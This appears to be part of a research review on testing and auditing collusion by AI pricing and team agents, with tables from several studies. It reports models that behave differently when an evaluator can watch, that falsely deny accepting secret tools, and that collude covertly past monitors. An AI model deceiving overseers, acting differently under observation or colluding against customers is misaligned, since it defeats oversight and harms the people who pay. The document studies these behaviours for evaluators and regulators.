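Zeng and Rudzicz looked for this effect in four much newer models. Before some offers, they added a sentence saying that an outside evaluator could or could not inspect the model's decision. The table shows selected acceptance rates, each based on 50 offers.

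| Model and offer | No evaluator mentioned | Evaluator can inspect | Evaluator cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hints, unfair | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, hints, unfair | 28% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5, channel, unfair | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, channel, neutral | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, either tool, neutral | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved roughly as a strategic agent would, accepting less often only when the evaluator could see the decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that couldn't see the decision, so the mention itself seems to have triggered the refusals. Each rate averages five versions of the prompt, which differed only in the players' names and the phrasing of the added sentence. The reported spread around Claude Opus 5's 20 per cent acceptance rate is so wide that the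 model must have accepted every time with one version and never with the other four.

Some models later denied accepting a tool. Zeng and Rudzicz asked each model that accepted a tool to report whether it had. The model said no in 72 of the 456 cases involving the secret tools, and in 65 of those 72 it had kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the observer could see only the model's own report. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the tool and Claude Opus 5 never did. Testers should take acceptance rates from system logs, because a model's own account may be false.

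These prompts explicitly mentioned the evaluator, but in practice a model has to infer that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Its main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

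If a model recognises that it is being tested, its measured propensity to collude could be too low or too high. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a pricing test, for example, a model might keep prices high because no real customer would pay them.

The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave little differently when they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. High scores on EvalDetectBench therefore don't prove that propensity tests are worthless. Still, according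 to the same paper, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment in 2026 because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### How many trials would reveal a rare tendency?

A model that behaves the same in tests and in use can still pass if it colludes rarely. Suppose it does so in 0.1 per cent of interactions, independently each time. The chance of seeing no case in 1,000 trials is

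(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of such tests would find nothing. In a million real interactions, the same model would collude about 1,000 times.

| True rate | Chance of no case in 1,000 trials | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one case | Expected cases in a million interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | about 30,000 | 100 |

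Current experiments are much smaller than this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 100 standard offers of each tool, but even if those trials were independent, 100 refusals would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3 per cent. Fish and colleagues used 21 runs per condition, which could show that high prices were common, but even 21 runs without high prices would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 per cent.

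The assumption that trials are independent is also optimistic. Because a model's answer to one prompt hardly varies, 1,000 repeats of that prompt may amount to little more than one trial of the situation it describes. A tester who can run 1,000 trials would learn more from trying 200 situations five times each.

Collusion also needs at least two willing agents. If two agents each agree to collude 0.1 per cent of the time, independently, both will agree in one encounter in a million. If they are copies of one model and the same unusual phrase prompts both to agree, the rate could be close to one in a thousand.

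### Do capability tests have the same faults?

A defender of propensity tests can reply that capability tests have much the same problems. A model can hide a skill by underperforming deliberately, and weak elicitation can fail to reveal it. A model that recognises a test may also cheat and appear more able than it is. EvalDetectBench is a capability test, and Li and colleagues found that its results depended on the questions they asked each model. Five fixed questions, which earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1, understated other models' ability to spot tests by up to 0.08 on the scale above. A model that can do something once in a thousand attempts will often fail every attempt in a short test, so rare success is hard to detect for the same reason as rare collusion.

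The reply is sound, and it means that a clean capability result deserves as much suspicion as a clean propensity result. But a tester who suspects weak elicitation can try better prompts and tools. Unless the model is cheating, these can only raise the estimate towards the most the model can do. Propensity has no such maximum, because a different wording, partner or level of pressure can raise or lower the result without making it more accurate. The PropensityBench average of 46.9 per cent would probably have been lower if the safe tool had worked half the time, and neither figure would be the models' true propensity.

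## What would a capability evaluation for collusion look like?

Collusion takes several skills, so a tester has to separate them before eliciting a model's ability to collude. Suppose two supermarkets use pricing agents that have never exchanged a message. To overcharge customers together, each agent has to recognise that the other would go along with higher prices, settle on roughly the same price, and keep to it even on days when cutting it would earn more. If someone is watching for cartels, the agents also have to avoid attracting attention.

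| Skill | What to measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a willing partner | How often the agent cooperates with agents that would collude and not with others | Choosing partners at random |
| Settling on a joint plan | How often agents that can't talk make the same choice | Chance, people, and the same agents when they aren't trying to match |
| Keeping to the plan | Whether the agent passes up a profitable price cut, and how it answers a partner's cut | The same agent beside a partner that never cuts |
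| Keeping it unnoticed | How often the partner understands and the overseer doesn't | The overseer's false alarms about innocent agents |

Collusion doesn't always require all of these skills. If a company pairs a coding model with a checking model, neither has to look for a partner. Sellers who collude tacitly may have little to hide, because tacit collusion is mostly legal. Scoring the skills separately can show which ones a model lacks, whereas a low score for overcharging could come from a weakness in any of the first three.

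### Recognising a willing partner

There is little evidence on how well agents can find partners to collude with, because experimenters usually choose the partners for them. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) tested whether language models could start colluding while a monitor read their messages. It found that some could do so unaided and others only with help, but its experiments used a known accomplice.

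The experiment with secret tools comes closer, because players chose their own partners. GPT-4.1 did worse than chance because it kept choosing Claude, which was unwilling, whereas a random choice among the three other players would have picked Claude only a third of the time. However, a fair test would have to give players some information about their opponents' past behaviour, because without it they have no good basis for choosing.

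A tester could have the agent play the pricing game against three scripted sellers in turn. One would match any price rise, one would always undercut, and one would price at random. The score could be

partner recognition = share of rounds at a high price with the matching seller − share of rounds at a high price with the other two

An agent that charged a high price in 80 per cent of rounds with the matching seller and 30 per cent with the others would score 0.5. An agent that always or never charged a high price would score 0. The Gemini sellers in Lee's mixed markets would probably score poorly, because they kept their prices up while the DeepSeek sellers charged less and earned more.

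### Settling on a plan without talking

Partners who can't talk may still make the same choice if one option, which economists call a focal point, stands out to both. For example, when two people can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, many say 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on this skill. It reused 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, whose answers provided a human baseline.

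Their measure is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If n players answer a question and m of them choose a particular option, then

coordination index = sum over all options of m × (m − 1) ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

Suppose ten players choose among four options, and seven take the first and three take the second. The index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) ÷ (10 × 9) = 48 ÷ 90, or 0.53. Aharon and colleagues then multiply by the number of options, which gives 2.1 here. Random choice would score about 1, however many options a question has.

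The experiment used three instructions: to pick an answer, to guess what a partner would pick, or to try to match a partner who was also trying to match them. The first shows how often players agree without trying. Under that instruction, the models agreed more often than people did, but their advantage shrank under the other two. When trying to match, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

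Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from similarity. Models from the same family matched each other more often because their answers varied less. Customers overpay whether two sellers agree through skill or similarity, but the difference matters for a capability test because agreement from similarity may disappear when rival firms buy their agents from different developers, while a real ability to anticipate another agent should carry over. A tester can estimate that ability by measuring how much the score rises when models try to match rather than simply pick.

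The order of the options could also produce false agreement, so the researchers ran each question 30 times in each of three random orders. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long rationale and then chose whichever option came first. Two agents doing this would agree if they saw the options in the same order, but might not otherwise. Setting the model to reason for longer didn't improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse.

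A simple change of prompt did help. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people, the models matched or beat the human scores in both cities. The poor Nottingham results came partly from weak elicitation, so a developer who had used only the standard prompt would have underestimated the models.

These questions are easier than price-fixing in one respect, since the players don't mind which answer they agree on, whereas two sellers may want different prices. The same study included a game with mixed interests, in which two players each assign every disk in a set to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, but if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value.

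The researchers matched GPT-oss against recorded human choices. With the standard prompt, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions both averaged 28.5 points, but the human partner averaged 18.8 with the smaller version and 32.0 with the larger. The larger version was better at avoiding disagreements that lost points, and only the human partner's score rose as a result. A test that counted only the model's points would not have shown this improvement, so testers should record both partners' scores.

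A round price can also be a focal point. Three sellers in the market that Keppo and colleagues studied settled on $2.00, which was both the joint-monopoly price and a round number. A tester can check which of these mattered by rescaling all prices and costs so that the joint-monopoly price is no longer round. If the sellers still settle on it, they are probably responding to profit.

### Keeping to the plan

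A tester could repeat the forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used on their pricing programs, but have a scripted rival undercut a language model. If the model is colluding, it should lower its price in response and later raise it again. The cut makes undercutting less profitable for the rival, and the later increase keeps the two sellers from competing indefinitely. Prices also drift for other reasons, so the tester needs matching runs in which the rival doesn't undercut the model.

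The small DeepSeek model in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* kept colluding when the researchers added random changes to each firm's demand. Its profit gain was 0.44 without noise, 0.48 with 15 per cent noise and 0.46 with 50 per cent. But each agent could see its rival's exact prices, so the tests did not cover markets with secret discounts, where a drop in sales may be the only sign that a partner has cheated.

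In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied a market where keeping prices high was harder because buyers could hold out for lower ones. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Whenever a buyer offered at least what a seller asked, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices.

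The researchers scored attempts to collude separately from results. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's plans but not its messages, and rated the signs of coordination from 1 to 4. To measure results, the researchers recorded how high and how close together the sellers' asking prices were, and how much the sellers earned. In some sessions an overseer read the messages between sellers, and in others the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission any seller that didn't maintain healthy margins.

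The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 sellers. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated as total profit divided by the average margin over $80.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
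| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could send messages showed more signs of coordination, asked for more than $90 on average, and moved their asking prices closer together over time. By the first two measures, they colluded. But if all 150 possible trades had taken place at $90, the sellers would have earned $1,500 between them. They earned less than half of that in every condition because buyers refused so many of their prices. Agrawal and colleagues note that sellers often made less money when they colluded more, although profits varied too much between sessions to be sure of this.

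GPT-4.1 was therefore good at agreeing on a high price but bad at choosing one that buyers would pay. A capability evaluation should report both results, since a later model might be good at both.

The pressure results are weaker evidence of collusion than they look, because the note gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a high price, whatever the others did. It said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this explanation. A tester could check it by putting one pressured seller among four scripted ones that compete. If that seller asks for as much as before, the high price doesn't depend on coordination.

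### Collusion inside a team

Agents that work for the same owner can also collude, and there may be no market price to show it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such teams. It cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a case where agents coordinating through message boards may pursue a goal other than the assigned one. The simulated teams schedule meetings, divide up software tasks or move patients and supplies between hospital departments. The researchers wrote the scoring rules, so they can calculate how well each agent did and how well it could have done.

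The main measure uses regret, which here means

agent's regret = the most it could have earned by changing only its own action − what it earned

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected colluders

In an invented example, six agents divide up tasks. Two share a private channel and have regrets of 1 and 3, an average of 2. The other four have regrets of 4, 6, 6 and 8, an average of 6. The coalition advantage is 6 − 2 = 4, meaning the pair came closer than the other four to the best result each could have had. This could be luck, so Nakamura and colleagues compare each result with a control in which all agents share one public channel.

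They ran this comparison on 19 models. When the agents had only their ordinary cooperative instructions, the private channel increased the coalition advantage for 11 models, which the researchers describe as unprompted collusion. But if the channel had no effect, 11 or more models would still show an increase by chance about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the channel increased the advantage for 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

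The test is therefore better at showing that models can collude when asked than that they collude unprompted. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues present as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent only suggests that the two avoid duplicating each other's work, which sounds like good teamwork. They also acknowledge that a private channel gives the pair both secrecy and more room to communicate. A second control could give the pair an extra channel that everyone can read. If the pair's advantage stayed the same, secrecy would not be its cause.

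A language model also read the conversations and scored them for signs of collusion. The scores barely correlated with the coalition advantage. Some agents planned in writing to collude and then took ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An evaluation based on messages would overrate these agents' ability to collude, because that ability includes carrying out a joint plan.

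Agents may also fail because they lack the power to succeed. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. A tester who gave the colluders only minor roles would be measuring their affordances rather than their capability, so a capability test should include at least one setting where the colluders clearly have enough power to succeed.

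### Keeping it unnoticed

"Secret Collusion among AI Agents" proposes that the EU's AI Office and the British and American safety institutes test frontier models for the skills needed for concealment. In the paper's tests, a trial counted as a success only if the partner understood a message and a monitoring model noticed nothing. More capable models succeeded more often, even though each was monitored by a copy of itself. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, failed at the most advanced methods, but it is now several generations old.

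When an overseer notices no collusion, the agents may be hiding it or there may be none. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) proposes a measure meant to separate the two cases. It compares how much the wording of a message affects the partner's actions with how much it would affect an outsider in the same position. If the wording affects the partner more, it may carry information that the outsider can't read. Because the measure is meant to detect only covert collusion, it should stay at zero for agents that don't collude, that collude openly, or that collude only because they share an incentive.

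The double auction gives some evidence on the same skill. The overseer soon caught the GPT-4.1 sellers discussing prices and restricted their messages. The sellers kept trying to coordinate under supervision, but with less success, and prices fell. They were not good at hiding their collusion. An evaluation that recorded only whether prices fell would have missed the continued attempts.

### One model, six results

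The small DeepSeek model shows how much a result can depend on what the tester does. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* had two copies of the model play the pricing game for 300 rounds, 20 times per condition, and either varied the instructions or steered the model by altering its internal activations.

To steer the model, the researchers replayed earlier games from many different rounds and found the 50 moments that had most increased later profits and the 50 that had most reduced them. They then took the average difference between the model's activations at the two sets of moments. Adding this difference while the model reasoned made it more collusive, and subtracting it made the model more competitive.

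The last column of the table, calculated from the demand formula, gives the profit gain the sellers would have had if both had charged the average price in every round.

| Condition | Average price | Profit gain | Profit gain at a constant price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to maximise profit | $1.669 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Told to collude | $1.782 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Steered towards collusion | $1.766 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
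| Steered towards competition | $1.494 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Told to avoid collusion | $1.900 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Told to avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | $2.068 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

The 0.44 reflects propensity, because the instructions mentioned only profit, but it applies only to that prompt and that market. The figure fell to 0.15 with three sellers, in a market adjusted to keep the competitive and monopoly prices about the same. But when the researchers told the three sellers to collude, the profit gain was 0.64, about the same as for two sellers given that instruction, so the extra seller had no clear effect on the ability to collude.

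The 0.78 is a lower bound on capability, because stronger elicitation might raise it. The steered model had only the plain profit instruction, so a tester could combine steering with an instruction to collude, or train the model on the game. Steering also produced a higher profit gain than the instruction to collude, even though the steered sellers' prices were slightly lower. The last column suggests this is because they lost little profit to erratic or mismatched prices.

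Steering the model towards competition reduced its profit gain to 0.01, but this doesn't mean that it had lost the ability to collude, since stopping the steering would restore the original model. A developer who tested only the steered version would learn that its propensity to collude was low, but would learn nothing new about its capability.

The last two rows are easy to misread. When the researchers told the model to avoid collusion, it became worse at pricing and customers paid more. Its profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.19, which could be mistaken for obedience, but the average price rose to $1.90, close to what a cartel would charge. If both sellers had charged $1.90 in every round, they would have captured nearly all of a cartel's extra profit. They earned far less because their prices were scattered, and some were much too high.

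Adding a definition of a cartel made this worse. The profit gain fell to 0.01, the same as for the model steered towards competition, but customers paid $2.07 on average instead of $1.49. A test that reported only the profit gain would have scored these two results the same.

A stronger model did follow the instruction. When told to maximise profit, GPT-5.4 charged $1.55 on average, for a profit gain of 0.20. When also told to avoid collusion, it charged $1.47 and its profit gain fell to zero. Both the price and the profit then matched the competitive level, which is good evidence that the model priced competitively but not that it is unable to collude, since its published results don't include a run in which the researchers told it to collude.

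### What controls does a sound test need?

The tester should start with a single-seller test to check whether the model can price well without competitors. As the only seller, the small DeepSeek model earned just 72 per cent of the possible profit when told to maximise profit, but 88 per cent when told to maximise demand. Weak pricing may therefore have limited its highest collusion score as much as weak coordination did. If a model fails the single-seller test, a low collusion score is inconclusive.

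Results should include prices and profits for each run, because averages can hide the scattered pricing described above. The tester should also try several ways of bringing collusion out, since the obvious one isn't always the best, and use the highest result that can be repeated in fresh runs. When the researchers hinted that cooperating with a competitor could be profitable, the DeepSeek model's profit gain was 0.32, lower than with no hint. Nakamura and colleagues found that a simple request to maximise joint reward worked better than prompts that urged agents to deceive and manipulate.

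Instructions to collude can distort a test. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examined probes, which are small classifiers that try to detect collusion from a model's internal activations. The probes had seemed almost perfect, largely because they were detecting the instruction to collude rather than the model's decision to do so. A tester could make the same mistake in a capability evaluation by counting a model as colluding because its messages repeat the instruction. One remedy is to score only what the agents do. Another is to give all the agents the same instructions, let them choose freely whether to collude, and compare those that did with those that didn't.

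The model should be tested with copies of itself, models from other developers, and scripted agents that always compete or always cooperate. Each result also needs a matching control run without the opportunity being tested, such as a private channel or a view of the rival's prices. Test markets should be unpublished and change often, since a model that saw the pricing game in training may simply remember the monopoly price.

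Finally, the number of runs has to suit the decision that depends on them. Even after 20 runs of 300 rounds, the DeepSeek model's average of 0.44 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.58. A developer with a threshold at 0.5 could not tell from those runs whether the model's true average was above or below it. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, as it usually does, narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 150 runs.

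## Can audits of pricing algorithms detect collusion or the ability to collude?

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but a competition authority usually encounters a pricing agent after a firm has deployed it. The authority could then examine market prices, the records of one seller's decisions, or the agent's behaviour in a simulated market.

Market prices are evidence of conduct, because they show what customers pay. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose at German petrol stations after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing (cited in Lee and Park, 2026, *Faithful yet Collusive*). But a high price can have innocent causes, such as high costs, and it doesn't show which seller is responsible. One seller's records are evidence of that seller's conduct. A simulated market can measure an agent's propensity to collude if the agent gets its usual instructions, and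 its capability if the testers do all they can to make it collude.

### Regret as a sign of collusion

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that examines each seller separately. A competitive seller charges the price that earns it the most given its rivals' prices, while a colluding seller passes up a profitable price cut, usually because it expects its rivals to respond by cutting theirs. The audit measures the profit passed up, called regret. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, deliberately ignoring any price war that a cut might have started, because fear of a price war is often what keeps colluding sellers from cutting prices.

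In the standard pricing game, the regret of a seller that charges the same high price as the other sellers is the extra profit it could have earned in one round by undercutting them. The demand formula gives the following values.

| Shared price | Profit gain | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competitive) | 0 | 0 |
| $1.60 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| $1.75 | 0.82 | 2.6 |
| $1.85 | 0.97 | 5.0 |
| $1.925 (joint monopoly) | 1.00 | 7.4 |

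Regret, the profit a seller passes up, rises slowly at first, while the profit from collusion rises quickly. Sellers charging $1.60 earn 43 per cent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn, yet each passes up only about 2 per cent of its own profit. An audit that measures regret therefore has to be very precise to detect mild collusion.

### Calibrated regret

The audit uses a strict measure called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned by charging some other price each time instead. The auditor adds up these gains and divides the total by the number of rounds.

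In an invented example, a shop pays $1 for each unit it sells, and an auditor knows how many units it would have sold at every price.

| Price | Units sold, quiet day | Profit, quiet day | Units sold, busy day | Profit, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20 | $20 | 24 | $24 |
| $3 | 9 | $18 | 18 | $36 |
| $4 | 3 | $9 | 14 | $42 |
| $5 | 1 | $4 | 10 | $40 |

The shop charges $3 on two quiet days and $5 on two busy days, and earns $116 in total. It would have earned $4 more by charging $2 instead of $3 on the quiet days, and another $4 by charging $4 instead of $5 on the busy days. Its calibrated regret is therefore $8 over four days, or $2 a day.

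A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the shop's earnings with what the best single price would have earned over all four days. That price is $3, which would have earned only $108, so the shop has no regret by this measure. It would pass even though it charged $1 too much every day, because its knowledge of which days were busy made up for the overcharging.

Best-in-hindsight regret, the weaker measure, can fail even when sellers have no such knowledge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a market where both sellers' best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero, but both charge more than the competitive price in a fixed share of rounds and earn more than they would by competing. This can't happen if both sellers' calibrated regret shrinks towards zero.

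Calibrated regret also detects the collusion without threats that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described. In the simple version given earlier, the adaptive seller has almost no regret. The seller with random prices earned 0.125 a round but could have earned nearly 0.5 by charging just under its rival's price. Its regret is therefore about 0.375, and it would fail the audit.

### From records to a verdict

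A real auditor sees only what a seller sold at the prices it charged. The seller therefore gives the auditor the price, the quantity sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price in every round. The auditor doesn't need the seller's code or its rivals' prices.

Suppose the same shop chooses among three prices on each of ten quiet days. It charges $2 with probability 0.2, $3 with probability 0.7 and $4 with probability 0.1. It happens to charge $2 on two days, $3 on seven days and $4 on one day. The audit then has four steps.

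1. Estimate what each price would have sold. The auditor divides each day's sales by the probability of the price charged that day, and enters zero for the other prices. At $2 the estimate is 2 × (20 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 10 = 20 units a day. The same method gives 9 units at $3 and 3 units at $4.
2. Estimate the regret. At a cost of $1, the three prices earn $20, $18 and $9 a day. Replacing $3 with $2 gains 0.7 × $2 = $1.40 a day on average, and replacing $4 with $2 gains 0.1 × $11 = $1.10, so the regret is $2.50.
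3. Repeat the calculation for every cost the auditor considers plausible, and keep the lowest result. If the shop's cost were $1.18, prices of $2 and $3 would be equally profitable, and the regret would fall to about $0.79.
4. Add a margin for uncertainty and compare the total with a limit.

The estimates in this example are exactly right because the shop used each price exactly as often as its probability implies. In practice the estimates would vary, especially for rare prices. If a shop charges a price 1 per cent of the time, the auditor multiplies the sales on those days by 100, which also multiplies any chance variation in those sales.

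With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most a chosen threshold r will probably pass the audit, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will probably fail. Any other seller could pass or fail. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* also aims for a test that any good pricing algorithm could pass after small changes to collect the necessary data, though these changes would slightly increase its regret and require a slightly longer run.

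### What the 2025 version changed

The original audit worked only if the seller gave every possible price some chance of being charged in every round. Few sellers would want to do that, and some avoid certain prices for reasons other than profit, such as preferring $2.99 to $3.00. The 2025 version lets sellers leave prices out, but the auditor then makes the least favourable assumption about those prices, which is that the seller would have sold as much at each one as at the next lower price it does use. If the seller uses no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

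This adds little to the shop's estimated regret when the gaps between the prices it charges are small, but can add a lot when they are large. If the shop never charges $3.10, the auditor assumes 9 sales at that price, which adds at most 90 cents a day to its estimated regret. If it never charges $4, the auditor also assumes 9 sales there, for a profit of $27 instead of the true $9, so the shop wrongly appears to have passed up a large profit.

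An agent that settles on one price would therefore fail the audit, even if that price were the competitive one. This is a problem for language models, which often settle and usually output a price without any probabilities. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate the probabilities by grouping neighbouring rounds, as long as the algorithm's behaviour changes slowly. But a firm would still have to make its agent try other prices occasionally.

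The amount of data is also a problem. The proof in the 2025 paper guarantees the result when

rounds ≥ 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × highest price ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ lowest probability + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices and α the accepted chance of error. The formula measures sales as a share of all customers, so the regret of the sellers at $1.60 is 0.0052, and r has to be 0.0026 to catch them. With only three prices, none above $2 and none charged less than 10 per cent of the time, an error rate of 5 per cent requires about 7.6 billion rounds. At one price a second, that would take 240 years.

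The formula covers the worst case, so an audit may need far less data. Hartline and colleagues still think the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales, and they list reducing its data needs as an open problem.

### The seller's costs and motives

Overstating a cost by 18 cents cut the shop's regret by more than two thirds, and overstating a cost had a similar effect in a simulation by Hartline and colleagues. Two Q-learning programs set prices against each other for a million rounds and mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. The audit estimated one program's regret at 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but at 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the program would fail if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor accepted any cost up to 0.3.

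The program's owner had given it the true cost, so no deception was involved. The program had found prices that would have been competitive for a more expensive product. Hartline and colleagues conclude that an authority would have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market before relying on the audit.

These programs had no memory of earlier prices, so they were not colluding by the strict standard of Calvano and colleagues. The audit would still fail them if it used their true costs, because it measures how much profit a seller forgoes, whatever the reason.

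An audit that measures regret also penalises bad pricing. If two sellers always charged $2.829, the small DeepSeek model's average in the abstract maths version of the task, each would earn about 6 a round when it could have earned about 55, a regret of roughly 48. That is more than six times the regret of a perfect cartel's members, even though the two sellers would earn far less than competitive firms.

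Hartline and colleagues don't regard this as a serious fault, because a firm that wants profit has little reason to use an algorithm that pursues it badly. The argument is reasonable for a legal test, but high regret alone doesn't show whether an algorithm is colluding or incompetent. An auditor could partly distinguish the two by also looking at profits. When regret is high, high profits suggest a cartel and low profits suggest incompetence.

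### Coordination that leaves each firm's prices unchanged

Both methods described so far can miss coordination that affects only how sellers' choices vary together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid.

Suppose each of two bidders offers $8 half the time and $12 half the time. If they choose independently, the highest bid is $12 in three quarters of the auctions, and the seller receives $11 on average. If they always make the same offer, the highest bid is $12 only half the time, and the average falls to $10. The seller loses $1 per auction, but each bidder's own record still contains as many bids of $8 as of $12.

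A test that compares one bidder's record with a competitive benchmark can't distinguish coordinated bidders from honest ones, because their individual records don't differ. If the test flags 5 per cent of honest bidders, it will also flag 5 per cent of coordinated ones, however much data the auditor collects. This result holds only if the common influence on the coordinated bidders changes afresh in each auction. If the influence lasted from one auction to the next, it would leave a pattern in each bidder's own record.

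Xu and colleagues study bids, but similar arithmetic applies to customers who buy from the cheaper of two shops. If each shop charges $8 or $12 equally often, customers pay $9 on average when the shops set prices independently and $10 when their prices always match.

Two firms' bids can be linked without the firms communicating or knowing about the link, because both may use the same language model, which responds in similar ways to the same public information. To test this, the researchers gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each and had the resulting 60 agents bid in 200 simulated auctions. They removed the part of each bid that the item's features could explain and measured the correlation between the remainders. It was 0.053 between two agents running the same model and almost exactly zero between agents running different models.

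This is good evidence that a link exists, but not that it is harmful. The correlation was tiny (0.053) and varied by developer from about −0.05 to 0.17. It disappeared when the researchers made the models' answers more random, which a firm can do with a single setting. The models were mostly small and old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. It is debatable whether this is collusion, since neither agent responds to the other or tries to raise its profits at anyone's expense. The correlation requires no strategic skill, so a test of an agent's ability to collude wouldn't predict it.

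### Why comparing firms is not enough

An auditor with the records of several firms can look for bids that move together, and in simulations this exposed the coordination completely. Detection is harder in real markets. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids over 24 days from auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which 39 bidders competed for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. Many pairs with no known connection bid so similarly that a test with a 5 per cent rate of false accusations could flag only correlations above a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how the researchers filtered the data.

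More data would not lower that limit, because the limit comes from real similarities between honest bidders. Five bidders coordinating just below a limit of 0.50 could take an estimated 4.6 per cent of the sellers' revenue. But the bidders in these auctions do not run language models, and agents using the same model had correlations far below 0.50. Together, the two halves of the study show that such coordination is possible, but not that it has occurred.

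The regret audit has trouble with this conduct for a different reason. Bidders who vary their bids together can have less regret than honest bidders whose bids vary independently. An honest bidder whose offers vary randomly has some regret because random variation is never the best reply. When bidders vary together, each gives up less profit, because a high bid is less wasteful when the rival also bids high. In the simplest case, where bids move in perfect step, the best reply is to follow half of the common movement. A coordinated bidder follows all of it, so its error is half that of an honest bidder, whose entire random variation is error. In simulations, the profit that a bidder passed up fell from 0.019 with independent variation to 0.005 with almost perfect coordination.

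An audit lenient enough to pass honest but erratic bidders would therefore also pass coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues confirmed this in every simulation they ran but have not proved it in general. The result also holds only if honest bids contain that much random variation. An audit strict enough to stop the coordination would also rule out a lot of lawful bidding.

### Counting independent decision-makers

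Xu and colleagues propose that authorities count the independent decision-makers in such markets instead of trying to separate conspiracy from lawful similarity. In the Ethereum auctions, where one company may lawfully bid under several identities, five pairs of identities made very similar bids and rarely outbid each other. In each pair, the same operator ran both identities.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the bidders' shares, here their shares of leading bids.

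| Way of counting | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bidding identities | 0.066 | 15 |
| 23 known operators or single identities | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Operators, plus groups with similar bids | 0.278 | 3.6 |

The last column is 1 divided by the index. A market that seemed to have the equivalent of 15 equal competitors had between three and five. This doesn't prove that anyone behaved badly, but an authority can use it to see where a small amount of coordination could do the most harm.

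The count covers a single day, and only half of that day's bidders have labels identifying their operators. Grouping bidders by behaviour alone was unreliable, and with one setting it merged bidders labelled as belonging to two different operators.

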